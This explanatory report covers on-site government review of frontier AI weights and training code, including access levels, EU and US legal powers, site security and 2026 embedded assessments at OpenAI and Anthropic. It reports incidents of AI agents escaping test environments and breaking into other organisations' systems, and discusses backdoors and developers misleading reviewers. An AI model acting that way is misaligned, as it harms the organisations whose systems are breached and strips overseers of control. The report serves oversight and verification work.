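# Verifying frontier AI through on-site government review of model weights and training code

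## What an on-site review examines and what it is meant to settle

In an on-site review of a frontier AI model, government officials or government-appointed experts inspect the model's weights and training code on secure premises. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and the training code is the set of programs, settings and reward definitions that turned data into those numbers. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to models within a year of the state of the art. Governments have only begun to acquire the power to order such a review. For instance, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists source code, weights and hosting infrastructure among the things the European Commission may ask to see.

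On-site review is a form of verification, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Anyone can do a little verification by typing questions into a public chatbot, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) explains that such public testing has large gaps. It cannot reach systems that a developer runs only internally. A dishonest developer might also recognise testers by their prompts or internet addresses and give them special treatment. Nor may a model's answers reveal its history. If a model helps with something dangerous, for example, its answers alone may not show whether someone trained the safeguards away or whether the safeguards never worked.

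### From training code to a running system

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Text goes in as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a probability for every possible next token comes out. Those probabilities depend on the weights, of which a large model has many billions, and which start out random. Training adjusts them. The training code takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, works out which way to move every weight to reduce the error, and moves each one a small step in that direction. In its simplest form the rule is

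θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ, Bₜ)

where θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, Bₜ for the batch of data, L for the error, ∇L (the gradient) for how the error changes as each weight changes, and η for the size of the step. Developers repeat this a huge number of times, and that is where the computing power goes. Baker and colleagues count AI work as "large-scale" when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months.

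The developer then trains the model further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a program or a second model scores them. The scoring rule is called the reward definition. It may be only a few lines long, but it can determine whether training favours an honest "I don't know" or a confident guess. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment.

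A programmer can read training code but cannot read weights in the same way, because no one wrote them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is still inadequate for reliably verifying a frontier system's inner workings to another party. A reviewer also cannot infer the weights from the code, since the same code with different data produces a different model. A review therefore has to examine the code, the weights, and the connection between them.

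The weights are a file and need other software to answer a request. Serving software loads them onto chips, feeds in the user's text, picks tokens according to the model's probabilities and sends back the result. The developer usually adds other components. Hidden instructions, often called a system prompt, go in before the user's text. Filters block some inputs and outputs, routing software decides which of several models gets a request, and tools let the model search the web or run programs. The running system consists of the weights, the serving software and these added components.

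Two systems with identical weights can behave quite differently. Brundage and colleagues give examples of small changes that could matter, such as a looser filter threshold, a new tool, or different routing for some users or at some times of day. They also point out that developers rarely have just one model. Developers have multiple checkpoints, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Reviewers examine only the weights and code that the developer presents.

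### Degrees of access

Access to a model comes in steps, and each one opens up new kinds of evidence.

| Access | What the reviewer can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| API (a channel through which programs send requests to the model) | Send inputs and read outputs | Whether an answer reflects the model or a filter |
| API with safeguards removed | See what the model does without filters or trained refusals | The model's internal computation |
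| View of internal activations | Read the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer | Changing the model and seeing what happens |
| Full weights | Run, modify and retrain the model | How the weights came about |
| Training code and data | Study the training process and repeat parts of it | Work that the developer left out of the files |
| Staff and records | Question engineers and compare their accounts with logs | Whatever nobody recorded or will admit |

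The first two rows are black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs. White-box access lets an assessor read, run and modify the weights and observe the internal computation. Many levels of access fall between the two. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, may have a mixture of all these.

Definitions of "white-box access" vary, which matters if a law or contract promises it, because a developer could satisfy one definition while falling well short of another. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, put code, data and documentation in a separate category called "outside-the-box". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access, but typically not the training data. Brundage and colleagues include the data too.

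Reviewers have reason to go past the first two rows, which may not show why a model refuses a request. If a chatbot refuses to help with a nerve agent, the refusal may come from the weights or from a filter in front of them, and ordinary black-box testing does not distinguish the two, as Casper and colleagues note. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the filter will not go with them. An API with the safeguards off helps, provided the developer has really turned them off.

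Testers also can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones are worth trying. They can easily miss a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A reviewer with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that push the model towards a forbidden answer, or retrain the model slightly to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. Black-box access allows neither technique, though both can still miss problems.

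While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a stronger case for black-box testing. It treats such testing as the minimum for any audit because, it argues, the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. They aren't guaranteed if the developer can give auditors a different system from the one customers use. But the argument does show a limit of the table, which is that moving down it gives a reviewer more access to the files but no more access to the service. A reviewer with all the weights and code may therefore know less about what customers are currently receiving than someone with an ordinary account.

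Outside evaluators have mostly worked with limited access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators often had only black-box access, and had it for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Time should count as a form of access too, since full weights are of little use to a reviewer who has no time to run experiments on them.

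### Four questions

A review of weights and code tries to answer four questions:

1. What do the code and data do?
2. Did these weights come from them?
3. How does the model behave?
4. Is this the model in service?

A good enough answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the rest. Suppose a developer trains model A and shows it to reviewers, along with its training code. The reviewers find nothing wrong in the code, get matching weights when they repeat part of the training, and see A refuse to help plan a cyberattack. Meanwhile, the public service uses a modified version of A, which an engineer has trained for a few extra hours so that it refuses fewer requests from paying customers. The reviewers' findings about A are all correct, but they have not examined the model that customers use.

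The extra training could instead have happened before the review, with the developer serving exactly the file it showed. The reviewed and served files would then have the same hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes, and the code would still look harmless. Behavioural tests might catch the missing refusals, but they might not if the change affects only certain kinds of request. The direct way to find the extra training is to check whether the declared training produces these weights.

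Suppose the developer hid nothing. The weights come from the declared code and the service uses those weights, but the model helps with cyberattacks, which nobody foresaw. Only testing will reveal that. Or suppose the developer promised never to train on customers' private messages, but the training code loads them. The model may still behave well, so the evidence is in the code and the data.

Baker and colleagues make a related distinction between checking that a developer's declarations are accurate and checking that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. Of the four questions, where the weights came from and which model is in service concern accuracy, while what the code does and how the model behaves concern properties. A developer can pass either check and fail the other, for example by accurately declaring a model that breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues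 also want to know whether the developer has used its chips for something it never declared. The four questions do not cover this, because they start from files that somebody has already produced.

### Three kinds of developer

The value of the evidence depends on who supplied it and why. An honest but mistaken developer believes the reviewed copy is the one in service, when a deployment script actually loaded an older checkpoint. A careless developer doesn't know which checkpoint is in service because it never kept the records. A deceptive developer knows which checkpoint is in service and has prepared different files for the reviewers.

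These failures look different to a reviewer. A mistake appears as a mismatch, which the developer's own staff will probably help to explain. Carelessness leaves gaps, such as missing logs or a written policy that nobody interviewed seems to have followed. Deception may leave no visible sign. A complete and tidy record is evidence against carelessness, but a competent deceiver would supply one too.

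Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and estimate what they would cost. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months, relies mainly on API access and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. The second level takes months, adds staff interviews and internal documents, and might cost $1 million or more. It can catch negligence and cherry-picked test results, but not sophisticated fraud. The top two levels are meant to detect deception and could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the third level at least very difficult and the fourth infeasible. They consider all the cost figures very uncertain, and their audits cover whole companies, so a review of one model's files might cost less. Even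 if the estimates change, catching fraud seems likely to remain much harder than catching negligence.

One reason for the jump is that a deceiver gets to choose where to cheat. Baker and colleagues observe that a rational violator will go for the check that is least likely to catch it, which makes a verification scheme roughly as strong as its weakest part. Apply that to the four questions, with made-up numbers. If the checks on three of them would each catch a violation 90% of the time and the check on the last only 20% of the time, the deceiver faces a 20% chance of detection. A mistaken developer doesn't choose. If its errors fall evenly across the four, the same checks catch 72.5% of them. (Baker and colleagues add that the weakest-part rule ignores small violations spread over several checks.)

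### Why the review happens on site

The weights of a frontier model are among the most valuable things a developer owns, and they are easy to carry. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft, and they suspect there are more. Sending copies to a government office would give thieves another target. Even partial access can leak information. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators who see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and architecture.

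Training code typically depends on the developer's internal libraries, data stores and computing clusters, so a copy on a government laptop might be readable but would probably not run. The people who can explain the code are also at the developer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes inspections of AI developers as a combination of interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and potentially code reviews.

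Reviewers could do part of this remotely. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which reviewers run whatever analysis they like on a model through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. This would deal with much of the theft problem, but it does not by itself provide the training code or data, and reviewers have to trust that the interface connects to the model the developer says it does. Visiting in person reduces that dependence on trust but doesn't remove it, since the machines on the premises may still belong to the developer. Brundage and colleagues want a secure test environment to protect the company's secrets and to keep the company from watching or influencing the tests. The second is harder to arrange in the company's own building.

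## The legal power to demand weights and code

A developer may give government reviewers access to its files voluntarily or because the law requires it. If reviewers ask for something the developer would rather not show, a developer that volunteered can limit or end their access, while one under a legal order risks a fine for refusing. The European Union can now compel access, while the United States mostly relies on agreement.

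### The EU procedure

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts general-purpose models under the supervision of the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Office gained enforcement powers over the models' developers on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission normally starts by requesting information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act allows it to request the documentation that the Act already requires a developer to draw up, along with anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before the Commission sends the request, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer.

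An information request produces documents, mostly written by the developer. To examine the model itself, the Commission needs an evaluation under Article 92. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check its developer's compliance with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, which are roughly harms on a scale that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The article does not require an information request first in these cases, so the Office could probably skip that step in an emergency.

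Before any evaluation, the Office has to consult the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives. The Office may also hold another structured dialogue, this time about the developer's internal testing and safeguards. The Commission then requests access, stating its reasons, the deadline and the fines for failing to comply.

The European Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. Its implementing regulation, adopted in July 2026, lets it choose them through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate the choice, because much of the outside experience with frontier weights comes from such contracts. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI signed agreements giving four evaluation organisations access to checkpoints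 and source code, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The regulation does not automatically disqualify experts with these contracts, but a developer may object to an appointment.

A developer that refuses access can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A legal briefing on Mondaq explains that the same ceiling applies to ignoring an information request or answering it misleadingly. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. A deceptive developer might still prefer the fine to showing its files, so the Commission's separate power to keep a model off the EU market may matter more. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can use this power before it opens formal proceedings if there is prima facie evidence of a breach.

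### What the Commission can ask to see

Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. Article 2 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission ask for source code, weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the wording does not limit it to those levels. It can also set minimum speeds so that a developer can't satisfy the request with a connection too slow to run tests on.

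Hosting infrastructure is an important item on that list, because without it the reviewers could not check which files are answering users.

The list does not name training data, old checkpoints or training logs, although much of the work of checking where weights came from depends on them. The Commission could argue that employee-level access covers these records, or ask for some of them under Article 91. A developer could reply that Article 92 gives access to a model, not to the records of how it was made. It could also invoke the regulation's requirement that access be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. No public case has settled either point.

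The Commission may also require the developer to disable any logging that could track the reviewers' work, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the developer could collect the test questions and train the next version to pass them, or see which line of inquiry was close to a finding. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft would have let the Commission have logging measures "disabled and removed". The final text uses only "disable". Reviewers would have to get the logging switched off before they start and would still need a way to check that it is off.

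Articles 91 and 92 and the implementing regulation give the Commission information and access to a model, but no right to enter the developer's premises. A developer could provide both the information and the access remotely. The Commission sets the conditions of access, so it might be able to specify a secure room at the developer's office, but these provisions would not let it search the rest of the office for a second set of weights.

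The Act does contain a power of entry elsewhere. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, added a provision that the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Article 75a*. It allows AI Office officials to enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if someone obstructs them. But it applies to AI systems rather than to general-purpose models as such. According to Mondaq, it covers systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and border management.

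A chatbot built on its developer's own model would normally qualify. Officials inspecting the chatbot may examine any material relevant to their task, and the article lets them use what they find for the purposes of the AI Act. It is unclear whether this would give them access to the weights, but it looks like the EU's best legal basis for entering a developer's premises.

### The requests so far

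The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as the 29th, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the 24th, which is probably more reliable because Mätzler, who wrote it, represents developers in these dealings. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

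More urgently, the AI Office asked about incidents over the summer in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broken into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that both companies volunteered documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In early November, the Office asked the two companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the Commission had learnt of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. This seriously limits what information requests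 can reveal, because even an honest developer cannot report incidents it has not noticed.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had opened an Article 92 evaluation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, but a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". Formal proceedings can end in a fine without anyone inspecting model weights, and the Commission does not need to open proceedings before it asks for access.

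Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still being tested, because it exempts research. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, regulators might have the power to examine a model only after an accident, when a review before release could have been more useful. Bloomberg's sources argued that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

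The Commission would also need people to carry out an evaluation. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### The United States

The United States has no direct counterpart to Article 92. The closest equivalent is a set of voluntary agreements between major developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department. CAISI evaluates models for national-security risks before release, focusing on cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The first agreements, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, promised access to major new models before and after release. Access to a model need not include access to its weights, and developers can decline requests.

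The centre is also short of money and leadership. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that it had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and no permanent head. It had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its staff had recently been told to report informally to the White House. (It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

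On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which added a second voluntary channel. Government agencies build a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days and that the final order creates no licensing requirement.

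The order, as published in the Federal Register, refers to access to covered models, subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and leaves the details to a framework. According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), the White House finalised that framework in early August. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not tell whether "access" meant access to the weights or only through an API. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

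On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a list of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the approach self-regulatory. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord may well get more outsiders into developers' offices than the EU procedure has so far, but the auditors will work for the companies, and officials gain no right to see what the auditors see.

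The states have more coercive tools. Audit legislation, such as Illinois's SB 315, can require outside scrutiny of a developer, but it doesn't necessarily give any official a right to the weights. Litigation might provide access to them. American courts can order a party to produce relevant evidence, and in software disputes they often let the other side's experts read source code on an isolated computer under a confidentiality order. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, ITPro reported. But a lawsuit is a slow way to review a model, and it usually comes after the harm.

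In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a compulsory federal evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. Developers would have to provide code, training data and weights on request. Those that did not comply could not deploy their advanced systems, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill would go further than Article 92 because developers would always have to participate in order to deploy, whether or not anyone had decided to investigate a particular model. It has not become law. Two other proposals, the FRONTIER and Great American AI drafts, are part of the same debate over compulsory disclosure and licensed verifiers (private bodies that the government authorises to do the checking). Both remain drafts.

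### The UK and China

Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money than CAISI but also obtains access by agreement with developers. China legally requires companies to cooperate. Article 19 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, requires companies under inspection to explain the source, size and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. The companies must also give the authorities necessary technical and data support. The article mentions neither weights nor source code, although "necessary technical support" could perhaps cover both. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

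### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

A law that lets a government demand code may conflict with trade agreements the government has already signed. Several agreements now forbid states from demanding source code as a condition of entering a market, because software companies worried that states would pass the code to local competitors.

| Agreement | What a state may not do | Room for a regulator |
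|---|---|---|
| USMCA (United States, Mexico, Canada), Article 19.16 | Require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | May require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure |
| CPTPP (Japan, Canada, the UK and others), Article 14.17 | Require access to source code on the same conditions, but only for mass-market software outside critical infrastructure | No express exception for investigations; may require changes to code so that it complies with the law |
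| EU–Japan, Article 8.73 | Require access to source code | Exceptions for competition law and intellectual property |
| EU–UK, Article 207 | Require access to source code | Similar exceptions, plus one for regulators protecting the safety of users online |

These agreements also have general exceptions for aims such as protecting life or public order, and exceptions for national security. The EU–UK agreement adds that such exceptions can apply to certification procedures.

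The dispute is about whether the USMCA exception covers routine review. Critics of the clauses point to the word "specific" in the exception. They argue that a regulator that already suspects a company can ask for its code, but a programme that examines every frontier model before release is not tied to a specific investigation. It would also make access to code a condition of sale, which the clause forbids. Defenders reply that "inspection" and "examination" are ordinary words for routine supervision, and that a review of one named model is specific enough.

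The defenders seem to be right where a regulator picks a model, gives reasons and protects the code, as Article 92 requires the Commission to do. The critics' reading fits better where every developer must file its code before selling anything. CPTPP members would find demands for code harder to justify because their clause has no exception for investigations. They would probably argue that a frontier model running in its owner's data centre is not mass-market software, or rely on the general exceptions.

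Weights may not be covered by the clauses, since no programmer writes weights and none of the four articles mentions them. A state could therefore be freer to demand the weights than the code that trained them, even though losing the weights is more dangerous, a result the drafters presumably did not intend.

Source-code clauses in trade agreements matter less in the most prominent cases than the debate over them suggests. The EU and the United States have no trade agreement with such a clause, so none limits the Commission's demands on OpenAI or Anthropic. A Canadian regulator that wanted the same files would have to take the USMCA's clause into account.

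### When the developer or its servers are abroad

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established, as the redlined text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The Commission can address its requests to a foreign developer or to its representative in the EU, but it can't send officials to a developer's data centre in Texas. Even the power of entry in Article 75a covers only premises in the Union.

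The Commission can order the developer to provide remote access or to bring a copy of the weights to a secure site in Europe. Either way, the reviewers lose the advantages of working on the developer's premises. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it, but American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines, so the Commission would have to collect from the developer's assets and income in Europe. The Commission can also block sales. These threats work on a company that earns a lot in the EU and has offices there, but less well on one that could leave the market. Political retaliation is also a risk, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

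The alternative is to go through the developer's home government, which can order access on its own territory or let foreign reviewers join its inspection. This requires an agreement between the governments, and each would want assurance that the other's reviewers won't take its companies' secrets. A foreign government could block the arrangement by refusing to let weights leave the country. If a foreign developer runs a model only internally, or a foreign state has trained one for itself, a government has no sales to block and would depend almost entirely on such an agreement.

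## Setting up the review: place, hardware, staff and secrecy

Once a developer agrees or is forced to open its files, someone has to decide where the review will take place and whose computers it will use. Developers mainly worry that the weights will leak, while reviewers mainly worry that they are looking at the wrong weights. Most choices of site ease one worry but make the other worse.

### Four places for a review

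| Place | Who controls the machines | What reviewers bring in and take out | What a thief could gain | How a developer could mislead reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's offices | The developer | Usually nothing in; screened notes out | No extra copy of the weights, but perhaps a reviewer's login | Connect them to a specially prepared server, or watch their tests and adapt |
| A government secure facility | The government | Their own tools in; whatever the government's rules allow out | A second full copy of the weights and code | Deliver a different model from the one in service |
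| A neutral site | A third party, or both sides together | Whatever the two sides agreed beforehand | A second full copy, perhaps with less experienced guards | Deliver a different model |
| A sealed computing environment | Whoever owns the hardware, although encryption should keep the owner from seeing inside | Tests in; results in an agreed format out | The results, or everything if the seal fails | Load different weights before the seal closes |

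The developer's offices are the easiest place to start because everything already runs there. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that developers constantly change their models, tools and permissions, so a replica for outsiders would go out of date. Outsiders would also struggle to check that it matched the original.

Charnock and colleagues describe the detailed rules other industries have for such visits. A bank inspected by the European Central Bank must provide a lockable room with workstations, and the inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems. When American courts let experts read source code in patent cases, the experts work at the offices of the owner's lawyers and remove no copies, and every visit is logged. These arrangements suit training code and logs but are too restrictive for the weights, which reviewers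 need to run and sometimes retrain.

At the developer's offices, a reviewer who asks for the production model can't be sure that the company's terminal is connected to it. In a government facility, the developer can't adjust the model in response to the reviewers' questions or see what they are testing. Officials can also use classified tests, such as the American test of hacking ability, which they might not be able to take into a company's office. A government facility is therefore a good place to find out what a model can do, but reviewers there are cut off from the running system and from most of the people who built it, so they can't easily find out whether anyone is using the model.

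A neutral site has the same drawbacks and needs a third party willing to be responsible for someone else's weights. It seems to offer little benefit when a developer's own government does the review, but it makes more sense when the two sides are governments of different countries.

A sealed environment is a stricter version of the remote interface that Casper and colleagues proposed. Reviewers submit a test, and the machine runs it on weights they never see and returns only the results. If the environment works as intended, the developer doesn't see the test either. The chips can issue a signed statement of which software they loaded (remote attestation), but this does not show that customers get the same model that was tested.

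Sealing also makes white-box work awkward. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer produces 16,000 two-byte numbers per token. A single token then generates 3.2 megabytes of activations, and a 1,000-token prompt generates 3.2 gigabytes. If that much data could leave, someone could hide weights in it and smuggle them out, so the analysis has to run inside the seal. When the analysis crashes, the reviewers may have only an error message to work with.

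### How quickly the weights could leave

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each one in 8 bits. The file is then 8 × 10¹² bits, or 1 terabyte, and

time to copy = 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ connection speed

Copying one terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. A security team that needs a day to notice a strange transfer would be far too late to stop the faster copy but would have plenty of time to stop the slower one. Putting the review machines on a slow connection is a cheap and effective precaution. A daily limit can be even stricter. If only 10 megabytes a day can leave the review room, enough for thousands of pages of notes, copying the weights would take about 274 years.

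Training code is much smaller. A million lines of 40 characters each take up 40 megabytes, which the 1-megabit connection could send in a little over five minutes, or in four days under the daily limit. Some of the most valuable secrets, such as a trick that makes training cheaper, may be short enough to memorise. Limiting how much data leaves can therefore protect the weights, but someone has to read the outgoing data to protect the code. Neither measure stops a reviewer from copying files to a portable drive and carrying it out, which is why secure sites search people and disable the ports on their computers.

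### The hardware to run the model

To answer at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The trillion-weight model needs 1 terabyte for this alone. It also has to store two sets of numbers per layer for every token in a conversation, so that later tokens can refer back to earlier ones. With 100 layers, 1,024 numbers in each set and 2 bytes per number, this takes

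2 × 100 × 1,024 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.41 megabytes per token

Five simultaneous conversations of 100,000 tokens each would need about 205 gigabytes. Another 100 gigabytes for temporary results would bring the total to about 1.3 terabytes. Nvidia's DGX B200, a server with eight accelerators, has 1.44 terabytes of memory, just enough to run the model. Reviewers would need 17 chips if they used older 80-gigabyte ones.

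Retraining takes much more memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its gradient and a running record of past gradients. For a trillion weights, that is 16 terabytes, or 12 of the same servers, not counting temporary results. Reviewers can avoid most of this memory use by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small add-on.

A government facility could test a very large model with one or two servers costing several hundred thousand dollars each. But each server draws about 14 kilowatts at full load, so an ordinary secure office probably wouldn't have enough power or cooling. The developer's offices already have the hardware, but the reviewers would compete with the company's own researchers for it, so the reviewers should get a guaranteed amount in writing.

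### What developers allowed in 2026

Outside assessors tried out several on-site arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI during five engagements in 2026. They came by invitation and mostly studied how the companies supervise their own AI agents, but government reviewers would need many of the same arrangements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took part in all five engagements, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, joined two.

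| Start | Developer and assessors | People and time | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic; METR | One person, three weeks | Internal systems for monitoring agents | Only some of those systems |
| July | OpenAI; METR and Redwood | Three people, six days | Records of agents' actions, answers from staff | No queries to the model involved, no direct access to infrastructure data |
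| 21 July | OpenAI; METR and Redwood | Two people, three weeks | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff | Escorts, and laptops that stayed in the building |
| October | Anthropic; METR | Six people, ongoing | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| November | OpenAI; Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce | Six people for four months at Apollo | Checkpoints, source code, training data and staff, depending on the task | Mostly pre-approved staff, no internal messaging |

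Charnock and colleagues count the March visit as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR's *Updates* describes it as a three-week exercise by one staff member.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes their work on the premises to understand what the agents had done. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to see more data and run more experiments, according to a passage from their full report that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of the paper. Assessors can therefore get more data if the first batch is inadequate, at least from a cooperative company.

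Charnock and colleagues say they had too much material to read themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that the agents used the same model responsible for some of the bad behaviour. Reviewers who expect to read a lot of records should probably bring a model from a different source. They will also need hardware to run it if the site has no internet connection.

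The second OpenAI engagement became public only in October. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and OpenAI supplied their devices.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a longer arrangement. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as the three exceptions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about architecture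 leaks because assessors may also work for other companies, although the company says it will generally try to share details when there is a good enough reason.

Anthropic normally withholds a model's architecture even from assessors with "employee-level" access, which would be a serious problem for a government review of weights and training code. Training code has to specify the architecture, and anyone who opens the weights can work out much of it from the sizes of the tables of numbers inside.

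*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of OpenAI's 16 November agreements with its four assessors. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months, with access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, and the tools and computing power for its own tests. METR can sample checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will use its own software to study the models' internals. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

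These are much larger commitments than the earlier ones. METR's March visit took about 15 working days. Apollo's six people will put in about 500 working days in total if they all work full time.

### Objections from both directions

Developers worry about trade secrets. An outsider working on site will learn things that nobody meant to reveal. Charnock and colleagues mention overheard conversations and employees who say more in informal conversation than they would in writing. They suggest separating assessors from unrelated work, screening what they take away, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, assessors could in some respects be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be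 able to go straight to a rival. This seems right, but a year's wait would be a lot to ask of an assessor whose review lasted only three weeks.

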